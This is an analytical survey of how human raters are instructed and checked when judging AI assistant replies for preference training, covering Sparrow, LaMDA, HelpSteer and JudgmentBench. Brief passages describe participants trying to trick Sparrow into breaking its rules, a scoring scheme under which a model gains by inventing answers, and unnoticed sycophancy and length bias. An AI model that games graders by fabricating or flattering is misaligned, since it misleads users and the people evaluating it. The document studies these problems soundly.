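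These pairs look much like worked examples for raters. OpenAI says it aims to choose prompts near a difficult boundary, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several independent reasons support the same answer, so they don't show the reader what to do in hard cases. Raters would learn little from such examples, since they probably agree on them already.

It is unclear whether raters use the current Spec. When OpenAI published the first version in 2024, the technology news site The Decoder described it as a guideline for researchers and "AI trainers" who produce data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it uses the Spec for training and evaluation, and that the main audience is people, including its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. It did not list raters, but they may still work from instructions that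 OpenAI bases on the Spec.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) calls this document "a crucial part of our model training process" and describes it as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants, with the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A rater applying the constitution would have to decide which answer an assistant with that character would give, which leaves more to judgement than OpenAI's 2022 rule. Anthropic's September system card confirms that paid workers still choose between answers, but that does not show whether they use the constitution to do so.

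## Sparrow: rules, practice tasks and comprehension checks

OpenAI gave its raters a written definition of helpfulness, while Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what the word meant. For Sparrow, DeepMind's research assistant for information-seeking dialogue, Glaese and colleagues asked raters which reply was best, but they also broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules and asked about each one separately. Raters may find it easier to judge whether the assistant made a threat than whether a conversation went well.

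### Twenty-three rules and an overall choice

Most of the rules concern harm or deception. For example, Sparrow must not make threats or insulting comments, or pretend to be a person. In the conversation about the International Space Station, the user asks whether Sparrow would go to space, and it replies, "I'm a computer program, so I can't go anywhere!" The researchers based the rules on earlier work about the harms of language models and on advice from experts. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls the rules preliminary and says a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists, users and affected groups.

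Four of the rules are about helpfulness. A reply should:

- make sense;
- stay on topic;
- address the user's question or request;
- avoid needless repetition.

These rules catch the failures of a weak model but do little to rank good answers. Of the two answers about bread in the fridge, answer A gives only the explanation, while answer B adds useful advice and two unsupported claims. Both pass because they make sense, stay on topic, address the question and don't repeat themselves. The four rules don't specify how detailed or clear an answer should be, or require it to be true. Separate questions about plausibility and evidence partly cover truth, and raters can account for the rest only in their overall choice between the answers.

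For the overall choice, DeepMind asked participants which answer they liked the most. The project therefore combined both approaches that Röttger and colleagues distinguish, with prescriptive rules and a largely descriptive overall choice. Asking about the two separately should reduce the risk of what Coyne calls fragmentation, since raters can tell from each question whose standard to use.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each kind of data, fitting a preference reward model to the overall choices and a second model to the rule judgements, then used both in reinforcement learning. To collect the rule data, they asked participants to trick the assistant into breaking the rules. Participants still succeeded 8% of the time after training, but they succeeded roughly three times as often with the model Sparrow started from.

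### From the practice tasks to the final choice

Raters began with 5 to 10 practice tasks that the researchers had written. After each one, they saw the correct answer and an explanation. OpenAI had trained its summary raters in a similar way, but with comparisons drawn from the real data. Researchers who write their own tasks can isolate one point, for example by showing two replies that differ only in that one goes off topic.

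Raters then completed comprehension checks, which had clear right answers. The researchers kept data only from raters who passed at least 75% of them, which matches GopherCite's requirement of three out of four easy examples.

A good comprehension check removes raters who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, and leaves the rest free to disagree with the researchers. By contrast, a careful candidate with different tastes could have failed OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own rankings. A comprehension check also makes a later agreement rate easier to interpret, because the researchers haven't raised it by choosing people who think alike.

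A 75% threshold screens out guessers better when there are more checks. Someone guessing on four yes-or-no questions has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. With 12 questions, the chance of getting at least nine right is 7%.

In the main task, raters read the conversation and several candidate replies, some with evidence from the internet and some without. Before choosing the best reply, they judged whether replies were plausible and whether the evidence supported them. DeepMind says it asked these easier questions because checking whether an answer is correct is difficult even for experts. Mixing replies with and without evidence also let the reward model learn when people want a source, which they may for a claim about what astronauts do all day but probably not for a greeting.

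Raters judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by evidence 78% of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a false answer can pass both tests. GopherCite's raters, using much the same tests, had accepted the claim that Red Bull gives you wings.

### Agreement on the best reply

When raters chose the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. The 67% excludes ties, so it is somewhat too high if ties mark the closest cases.

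With three equally popular options, raters would match a third of the time by chance, and correcting the 67% agreement rate for this gives about 0.50. The reported alpha is a little lower, which could be because raters favoured some options or because the calculation included the ties. On a forced choice between two answers, an alpha of 0.44 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 72%, which is close to the rates for OpenAI's summaries, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Under the error model, if each rater finds the best reply with the same probability and mistakes fall equally on the other two, each is right about 81% of the time. This is close to the 83% for raters who agree on 72% of pairs.

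The practice tasks and checks therefore don't seem to have made the overall choice unusually consistent. The projects differ too much for a firm conclusion, and choosing between replies from similar models may be harder than choosing between the outputs OpenAI compared. But little improvement would be unsurprising, because the rules broke the judgement of conduct into narrower questions and left "which do you like most" as broad as before.

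Agreement also varied from rule to rule, as one would expect, since some rules require more judgment than others. A rater can point to the words in which Sparrow claimed to be human, but to call a repetition needless, the rater has to decide how much repetition the user needed. Measuring agreement for each rule, and not only for the overall choice, shows a developer which rules to rewrite or explain better.

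### One general rule against several specific ones

To test the benefit of splitting a standard, Glaese and colleagues compared specific rules with a general rule against harm, using two sets of dialogues, of 538 and 540. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one.

The specific rules also made violations easier to detect automatically. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.85 with specific rules and 0.77 with the general rule. Some of that gain may come from the test labels, because noisy labels lower even a good classifier's score.

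The result fits Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech and OpenAI's experience with its broad question about harmful outputs. Sparrow's experiment adds a direct comparison using conversations with an assistant.

This comparison doesn't isolate the wording of the question, though. The two conditions used different dialogues, and the rule can affect what people try to make the assistant do. Glaese and colleagues found that participants told to provoke general harm tended to choose easy targets such as medical advice. If the specific rules led to more blatant violations, raters would have agreed more often whichever question they were asked. A cleaner test would put both questions to comparable groups of raters about the same dialogues.

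Specific rules can also miss dangerous replies. For example, rules against threats and insults don't cover a reply that tells a user to leave a pan of oil heating unattended. The list of 23 rules includes a general one against harm, which can catch such cases but makes the labels less consistent.

The experiment also doesn't establish that splitting the judgment into parts works equally well for helpfulness. A reply usually counts as harmful if it breaks even one rule, so raters who agree on which rules were broken will agree on whether the reply is harmful. Raters judging helpfulness still have to weigh its parts against each other, even when they agree on each one.

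### Rules that only their authors share

Detailed rules can raise agreement by settling arbitrary questions one way or another. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Common Law Annotations* with six pairs of researchers. Each pair started from the same one-line definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's reply: how appropriate it was, how much information it contained and how human it seemed. The pairs then separately wrote their own guidelines.

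Two of the pairs judged 50 replies, discussed their differences for up to half an hour and judged the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to 50 new replies. Agreement fell on the new replies, but they needed far fewer repetitions to reach 0.7 again. Part of the gain from discussion thus came from settling particular cases, and part seems to have come from a clearer standard that the pairs could apply to new replies. The other four pairs discussed their differences but never judged the same replies twice, and none of them reached 0.7.

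Agreement was higher within the two successful pairs than between them. Lee and colleagues compare the process to common law, in which each country builds its own precedents from awkward cases. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, which suggests that people already agree more on what it means. Each group had only two people, so differences between individuals may explain some of the results.

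This isn't necessarily a problem for a developer who wants raters to apply its own standard. But if another company wrote its own 23 rules for good dialogue, its raters might agree with each other as often as Sparrow's did and still choose different replies.

### LaMDA: helpful for a given role

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google tested a family of dialogue models in two roles. In one, the model pretended to be Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain. In the other, it recommended music. Raters labelled each reply as helpful or not for its role, without comparing it to other replies. A reply counted as helpful only if the rater found it useful and judged it correct after doing their own research with a search tool.

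Giving an assistant a role removes some of the ambiguity in a request. "Play anything" could mean many things to a general assistant, but a user who types it to a music recommender wants a song, so a charming reply without a recommendation is clearly unhelpful.

Raters' conversations with the assistants produced 600 turns. A separate group received short descriptions of the roles, and three people from it labelled each reply. They marked 65% of LaMDA's replies in the Everest role as helpful, compared with 18% for a version without the additional training. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%.

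Unlike Anthropic's raters, these raters checked links as part of the task, and they marked replies with broken links as unhelpful. About 7% of the music assistant's replies contained a broken link. About 30% of the Everest assistant's replies contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source, which also lowered the assistant's score.

An absolute rating can mark both replies as bad, whereas a comparison label always has a winner unless ties are allowed. But an absolute rating can't separate two replies that both pass. If a developer turned the Everest ratings into comparisons by pairing a reply from each version at random, LaMDA's reply alone would be helpful in 53% of the pairs and the other version's alone in 6%, which leaves about 40% without a winner. If both replies came from LaMDA, about 55% of the pairs would have no winner, and reinforcement learning depends on comparisons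 between similar replies like these.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge they did not study patterns of disagreement between raters, and they report no agreement rate for helpfulness. They also say the complexity of human judgements limited their work on clarifying the instructions.

Splitting quality into parts doesn't guarantee high agreement, either. LaMDA's general quality score was based partly on whether a reply was sensible and specific to the conversation. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) used the same two criteria, with five crowdworkers rating each reply. Alpha was 0.41 for sensibleness and 0.45 for specificity, no higher than for the overall choice between Sparrow's replies.

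### Three tests and a quiz

*Are Akpans Trick or Treat* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2023) examines whether assistants are less helpful when asked about poorer countries. The title comes from GPT-3's reply to a question about akpans, a dessert from Benin: "Are you playing a trick on me?"

They defined helpfulness with three yes-or-no tests, and a reply had to pass them all:

| Test | What the reply must do | Fleiss' kappa |
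|---|---|---|
| Relevant and coherent | Stay on topic and follow logically from the conversation | 0.61 |
| Useful | Complete the task or move it forward | 0.79 |
| Informative | Add specific information, or ask for it | 0.68 |

Raters applied the first test first, and if a reply failed it, they marked the reply unhelpful and skipped the other tests. For each test, the guidelines gave a rule of thumb and examples with explanations. If a user asks to reserve a conference room and the assistant asks what day and time, the reply is useful because the assistant needs that information to make the booking. If a user wants Italian food and the assistant asks "Do you want Italian food?", the reply isn't useful because it only repeats the request.

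Training began with 24 worked examples. Candidates then judged 10 dialogues on all three tests and had to answer 24 of the 30 questions correctly to pass. Someone guessing at random would pass less than once in a thousand tries. The quiz was less effective at screening out mediocre raters, since a candidate with a 75% chance of getting each question right would still pass about 35% of the time. The 44 workers who qualified also had strong records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

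The kappa values in the table come from 254 conversations between people. On 1,192 replies from GPT-3, they were between 0.72 and 0.74. These values are well above Sparrow's 0.44, but the tasks were much easier. More than 70% of the GPT-3 replies were unhelpful, many of them obviously. For example, when asked about a monument, the model replied "In sickness, solve. In health, spare not." Raters should rarely disagree on three yes-or-no questions about a reply like that, whereas Sparrow's raters had to pick the best of three replies that might all be reasonable.

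Sun and colleagues also checked whether their definition matched what raters had in mind. They asked workers for their own criteria before showing them the definition, and afterwards offered a bonus for suggesting anything it left out. About 94% of responses contained no new criterion. This is encouraging, but the workers had already spent time applying the three tests and may have found it hard to think of other criteria.

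The researchers did not check whether answers were true, which they list as a limitation. Their automatic classifier, trained on the raters' labels, accepted descriptions of a radio transmitter in Luxembourg from both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, although one put its frequency at about 235 kHz and the other at 153 kHz. When ChatGPT said it had no information about another monument and asked for more context, the reply counted as unhelpful. Under this definition, a model can improve its score by inventing an answer, and raters can agree closely while rewarding it for doing so.

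### Rules leave the weights open

All three projects made parts of helpfulness easier to judge, but a developer still has to decide how to judge a reply that does well on one part and badly on another.

| | What raters judged | How correctness counted | How the parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | The best of several replies, and each rule separately | Plausibility and evidence, judged before the choice | By each rater in the overall choice; by an equal average for the rules |
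| LaMDA | Whether one reply was helpful for its role | The rater's own research | The reply had to be correct and useful |
| Sun and colleagues | One reply on three tests | Not checked | The reply had to pass all three tests |

Suppose two replies to the question about bread each break one of Sparrow's four helpfulness rules. One explains the staling well but needlessly says everything twice, while the other says it once and then drifts into the history of baking. Two raters could agree on every rule for both replies and still choose different replies, because one minds repetition more and the other minds digressions more. This is the same problem as with the weight w on correctness and completeness, but with narrower criteria.

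Rules can also conflict. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow declined and offered to talk about something else. It avoided helping with a crime but didn't give the user what they had asked for. Most people would approve of that refusal, but a list of rules without priorities is not enough to justify it or to settle milder cases, such as a question about a prescription drug that a pharmacist would happily answer.

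For training, Glaese and colleagues took a plain average of the rule scores, so a subject's weight depends on how many rules cover it. Suppose one rule in a list of 21 forbids expert advice. If the researchers replace it with separate rules on medical, legal and financial advice, the list grows to 23 and the subject's share of the average rises from about 5% to 13%, even though nobody has decided that expert advice matters more.

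Glaese and colleagues have a good answer to part of the objection, because they record the judgements on each rule separately. A developer can change the weights after collecting the data, and another developer can use the same data with different priorities. A single label for the whole response doesn't allow this. Thoppilan and colleagues merged many safety objectives into one score, which they call a key limitation of their work because it left little room to weigh the objectives differently.

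But the freedom to adjust applies only to the rules. When Sparrow's raters choose the best reply overall, each applies their own weights, which the label doesn't record. If the same replies had both rule judgements and overall choices, researchers could estimate the weights that best predict the choices. They would learn how raters make trade-offs on average, but not whether users would make them the same way.

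LaMDA shows what stating the weights looks like. To choose among candidate replies on general quality, the system used the formula

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply has that quality. Suppose one reply has estimates of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.3, and another has 0.75, 0.8 and 0.5. The first wins by 3.65 to 3.55. With equal weights, the second would win by 2.05 to 1.75. Google's researchers chose the factor of three because it worked well on all their measures, which is a practical reason and not an argument that sense matters three times as much as interest. Still, anyone who disagrees can see the number and propose another.

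Sun and colleagues avoided numbers by rejecting any reply that fails any test. This rule is clear and suits questions such as whether a reply is good enough to count as helpful, but it doesn't help with choosing between two replies that pass. Both answers about bread would pass the three tests, including the one with the false claims.

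## HelpSteer and expert raters: described rating levels and question-specific rubrics

Raters can use a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" to rank two replies that both pass Sun and colleagues' tests, but they may interpret those words differently. NVIDIA therefore wrote a description of each level. In 2026, two groups of researchers studied a more detailed aid, a separate list of criteria for each question.

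### A test for each strength of preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset that NVIDIA built with raters from Scale AI. Each rater first scored two responses separately, on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater then chose the better response, marked how much better it was and explained the choice in writing. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

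The guidelines ranked four qualities: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflicted, raters were to favour the one higher on the list. The guidelines also described when to use each level:

| Level | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The responses are equal on instructions and correctness, and differ in a small point of clarity or formatting, or only in taste. If nothing separates them, the shorter one wins. |
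| Better | One response is clearly stronger, but the other is still acceptable. The level also covers a flawed response set against one that fails completely. |
| Much better | One response is correct and the other is wrong, one follows every instruction and the other doesn't, or one is far easier to read. |
| Neither is valid | Both fail badly. |

Take the two answers about bread in the fridge. Both address the question, so the decision moves down the list to correctness, where A wins because B contains two false claims. "Slightly better" is ruled out, since it requires equal correctness. The choice between "better" and "much better" depends on whether B is a wrong answer or an acceptable answer with errors in it. Two careful raters could differ by one level, but they should agree on the winner. Other versions of B would change the label:

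| Version of answer B | Label under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Original, with two false claims | A is better, or much better |
| States that bread stays fresher in the fridge | A is much better |
| Same content as A, in a rambling paragraph | A is better |
| Correct explanation and storage advice, no false claims | Unclear: the advice may fill a gap in A or be padding |

The last version is the hardest, because raters following the guidelines must mark down both incomplete answers and irrelevant additions. It is also the kind of comparison developers need most once their models stop making obvious mistakes.

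The worked examples in the guidelines don't always help. The one for "better" shows two short, accurate answers about renewable energy and explains that "one could consider" the first better because of its additional information. That sounds more like a slight preference than a clear one.

The levels carried information that a reward model could use. WebGPT's researchers had ignored the strength of a preference in training, but Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by one, two or three according to the level. A "much better" label therefore counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The evidence is modest because Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among versions of each model.

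### How filtering produced high agreement

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the raw labels it was 0.489. They then processed the labels in three steps:

1. For each pair of responses, keep the three labels closest to each other and average them.
2. Discard the pair if those three labels are more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. This removed 10% of pairs.
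3. Discard the pair if the average rounds to zero. This removed 22% of the rest.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. Wang and colleagues call this strong agreement, but the procedure would produce high values from almost any labels. If three raters chose at random among the six levels, about 28% of pairs would remain after the second step, and weighted kappa among those pairs would be roughly 0.8. With five raters, every pair would remain, because at least three labels must favour the same response and any three such labels are within two points of each other. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore the better measure of how far the raters shared a standard.

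The third step removed pairs on which raters chose "slightly better" in opposite directions. With no tie option, this is the only way three labels within two points of each other can average about zero. Some of these pairs were probably toss-ups, and others may have divided raters with different tastes. Other researchers have since re-examined the disagreements that NVIDIA discarded.

Keeping only the closest labels can also remove correct ones when a minority is right. Suppose four raters slightly prefer the longer bread answer, but a fifth looks up the claim about vitamins and strongly prefers the shorter one. The fifth rater's label is the outlier, so it is dropped from the data.

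### Specialists for science, code and languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI again supplied raters for general prompts. It also supplied people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics prompts, and people with software engineering experience for code prompts. A second company, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for prompts in 13 languages other than English.

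The guidelines described every point on the correctness scale. A five meant the response was completely correct with nothing necessary missing, a four allowed a small omission but no misleading information, and a three meant the response mixed correct and incorrect information. Raters also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as an unwarranted refusal or a failure to address a false premise. They explained each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other response, then justified their preference in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine but not an AI model.

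Raters skipped any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. InstructGPT's trade-off rule called for extra caution on such high-stakes subjects. Because this dataset leaves them out, a reward model can learn little from it about some of the cases where a wrong answer does the user the most harm.

Weighted kappa was 0.890 overall, after similar filtering. It was almost identical for general prompts (0.896), science and mathematics (0.894) and code (0.897), and lower for multilingual prompts (0.857). The filtering makes these figures a poor test of whether specialists agree more than generalists. Specialists may still be worth hiring, since a programmer can find a bug that a group of non-programmers would all miss.

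Raters used the scale differently even with written descriptions of its levels. On general, science and code prompts, the combined labels clustered around "better" for one response or the other. On multilingual prompts they clustered around zero, as they had in the 2024 dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences between models. Neither explanation is complete, because Scale AI's raters had also labelled the 2024 data, and the code prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones. A developer that trains on preference strength should check that raters use "better" the same way in each batch.

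### What written reasons reveal

The explanations in the 2024 dataset averaged about 100 words. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether one explanation per comparison discussed each of 24 factors. They found that 90.1% of explanations mentioned factors close to the guidelines, such as relevance or truthfulness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with the user's beliefs or imitating the user's writing. They take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

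These percentages describe the reasons raters wrote down, which may differ from what swayed them. The guidelines had told them which qualities counted, and they were writing for an employer who might check their work. A rater swayed by a confident tone could sincerely report that the response seemed more accurate. Hardly anyone would write that a response was better because it flattered the user, and many wouldn't notice the flattery.

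The categories also make style look less important than it was. Good writing appeared in 38.0% of explanations, concision in 19.7% and clear structure in 13.5%, but the analysis counted all three as close to the guidelines. The 5.9% covers only qualities such as being polite, funny or persuasive.

Explanations are still useful for managing raters. Some described the two responses as equal, which reveals forced guesses that can't be seen from the label alone. Explanations can also show researchers that a rater misunderstood a rule, as they did in *TofuEval*.

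The raters' explanations didn't help in training. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a comparison before giving its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0. One would expect this if explanations leave out part of what drove the choice. But raters wrote in their own format, and the training set had only about 6,600 examples, so a larger and more structured set might have given a different result.

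A better way to find out what drives a choice is to change one feature of a response and see whether the preference changes. *JudgmentBench* later did this with response length.

### Learning a rubric from experts' choices

AI agents now write research reports that are much longer than the answers in the HelpSteer datasets, and a general list of good qualities may fit nearly all of these reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a separate rubric for each question from human choices between two reports.

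Lv and colleagues recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree. Each expert judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' labels on at least 80% of them, then discussed the results with a lead annotator. In the main task, experts read both reports in full before comparing them on fit with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The guidelines gave no fixed weights for these qualities because the researchers wanted to capture how people make trade-offs between them. Experts couldn't declare a tie, and the guidelines gave the order above as a tie-breaker. The researchers expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that took less than three.

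Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. This is close to the rates for OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT, even though the researchers had deliberately kept the two best reports for each question and removed obvious failures. Agreement varied by subject:

| Subject | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
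| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that law and science are easier to verify, while the arts are more subjective. That is plausible, but the reports on artistic subjects may also have been closer in quality, which would lower agreement even among people with identical tastes. The gap is also smaller than one might expect, since experts disagreed on a quarter of the legal comparisons.

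To turn these choices into rubrics, the researchers trained a language model as a rubric generator:

1. The generator reads a question, without seeing the reports, and writes several possible rubrics. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 if it describes an error.
2. A second model scores both reports on every criterion.
3. A report's total is the weighted average, Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight), with each score scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
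4. A rubric earns +1 if the report that most experts preferred gets the higher total, and −1 otherwise. Another model's opinion of the rubric adds to this reward, and faulty formatting reduces it.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write rubrics like those that earned the most.

Suppose the generator writes three criteria for the bread question: explains why starch recrystallises (weight 5), gives storage advice (3) and makes false claims (−2). Answer A meets only the first, so its total is 5/6, or 0.83. Answer B meets all three, including the one for false claims, and gets (5 + 3 − 2)/6, or 1. If most experts preferred A, this rubric gets a reward of −1. The generator can then learn to give storage advice less weight or to add a criterion for accuracy. The experts' choices gradually shape the rubric weights in this way, although the experts never state any weights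 themselves.

A typical learned rubric had 13 criteria. For a report on common network failures, the generator gave a weight of 5 to covering several types of failure, 4 to explaining their causes and symptoms, and 1 to using concrete examples.

### What 65.68% accuracy means

On pairs held out from training, the best generator's rubrics matched the majority's choice 65.68% of the time. A general human-written rubric for research reports matched it 48.78% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and conclude that ambiguous pairs account for most of the remaining error.

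But the 71.4% compares one expert with another, while the 65.68% compares the rubric with a majority of three. The error and toss-up models set very different limits for a perfect judge:

| Match with the majority of three | Error model | Toss-up model |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 92% | 71% |
| Another expert of the same ability | 78% | 71% |
| The learned rubrics | 66% | 66% |

The rubrics are already close to the limit if most disagreements were toss-ups, but if most were mistakes, they have much room to improve and score about 12 points below one more expert. Three votes per pair are too few to tell which is true. The test set was also small, at about 565 pairs, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 62% to 70%.

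It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubrics. GPT-5 matched the majority 59.93% of the time when it chose the better report directly, and 60.80% when it first wrote a rubric for the question. The smaller model that became the best generator matched the majority 54.53% of the time without a rubric and 58.54% with one, which rose to 65.68% after training on human choices. Lv and colleagues don't compare this with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, so their results don't show whether the rubric adds accuracy or only an explanation.

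The learned rubrics did help train systems to write reports. On a benchmark of research reports scored by an AI judge, a system trained on the learned rubrics scored 49.3, compared with 42.9 for one trained on the general rubric and 43.4 for one trained on GPT-5's rubrics. All three systems used the same starting model and workflow.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* directly tests whether experts judge better with detailed criteria. The researchers took 30 tasks of the kind large US law firms handle, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting objections to a subpoena. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. For every task, an AI model produced documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by prompting the model for more or less of six qualities, including precision, completeness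 and nuance.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, then judged the documents. On some tasks a lawyer scored each of three documents with the rubric, and on others the lawyer compared the three documents two at a time and picked the better of each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Direct preference | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
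| Correlation with the intended order after pooling all judgements on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% on the first measure and a correlation of about zero. The gap is much wider after pooling because averaging removes random error. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels within a task. If each independently has a 67% chance of choosing the intended winner, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. Rubric scores started so close to chance that averaging improved them little.

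The criteria explain much of the weakness. When the researchers compared documents from different quality levels one criterion at a time, about 75% of the comparisons were ties. Many criteria concern whether a document contains a particular point. The same model wrote all the documents from the same materials, so two documents would often both include the point or both miss it. The documents were meant to differ partly in how deeply they analysed an issue or how firmly they reached a conclusion, which such criteria don't capture well. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six intended qualities, but mostly completeness.

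The remaining quarter of comparisons did little to distinguish excellent documents from good ones. The excellent document scored higher on a criterion 13.3% of the time and lower 11.1% of the time. With about 13 criteria per task, two documents' scores would typically differ on only about three, and those three would favor the worse document almost as often as the better one.

### Length explains much of the advantage

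The intended order has a serious weakness as a standard. The higher-quality document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order almost every time.

To test the effect of length, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose length adds L points to the preference when it favours the excellent document and subtracts L when it doesn't, while everything else adds Q. Then

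50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, and the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time if length had been equal.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten versions may have been better in substance as well as longer. Still, the experiment showed an influence that could easily have been absent from written reasons, since a lawyer who prefers the longer document can truthfully call it more thorough.

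The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, chose the intended winner only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been careless, or they may have been less impressed by the features that made a document "excellent" in the experiment. If the second explanation is right, matching the intended order is a doubtful measure of legal judgement.

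### When finer criteria help

*JudgmentBench* therefore counts against the assumption that adding criteria always improves a judgement, though it doesn't establish that lawyers judge quality better without a rubric. Detailed criteria help only if the answers differ on them and they reflect what matters. Sparrow's specific rules met both conditions for harm, because a single threat makes a reply unacceptable. A checklist of legal points is less useful for comparing two documents that both cover the basics.

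Lv and colleagues' results fit this view. Their general rubric failed to separate good reports, and the most successful rubrics were the ones training had selected for doing so. Selecting criteria this way is risky because a rubric generator, like a reward model, can learn to reward length, in this case through a reasonable-sounding criterion such as "comprehensive coverage".

A rubric can also record flaws that a preference can't, such as a filing deadline missing from the winning document. The lawyer can then correct the document, and the developer can see what its model keeps getting wrong. As with Sparrow's rules, a developer can change the rubric's weights later. Once experts have written a rubric, an AI judge can apply it to thousands of answers, so the extra minutes per human judgement matter less.

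A rubric score may even be correct where an overall preference is wrong. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, the average points earned rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 10.3 for excellent ones, but deductions for faults also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, so the totals were almost level. GPT-5.4 may have penalised the longer documents unfairly, or they may have contained more errors, which a lawyer spending two minutes on a comparison could easily have missed. The study also used only one set of rubrics, and better ones might have recovered more of the intended order.

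*JudgmentBench* suggests using a rubric to inform the comparison but not to decide it. WebGPT's raters did roughly this when they marked unsupported claims before making an overall choice. For the legal tasks, a lawyer could check each document for missing deadlines and invented citations, then choose the better document overall. To find out whether this works, researchers would need to compare it with choices made without a rubric, using documents of equal length.

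## Repeat studies: why raters disagree and whether they keep to their choices

The HelpSteer2 labels that NVIDIA discarded are useful for finding out what makes raters disagree. Asking the same person to repeat a comparison shows how much of the disagreement comes from people who would not repeat their own choices.

### What divides raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reexamined the individual HelpSteer2 labels and studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

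After reading 100 contested pairs from each dataset, the researchers listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
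| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims and broken outputs | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Raters disagreed over refusals mainly in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

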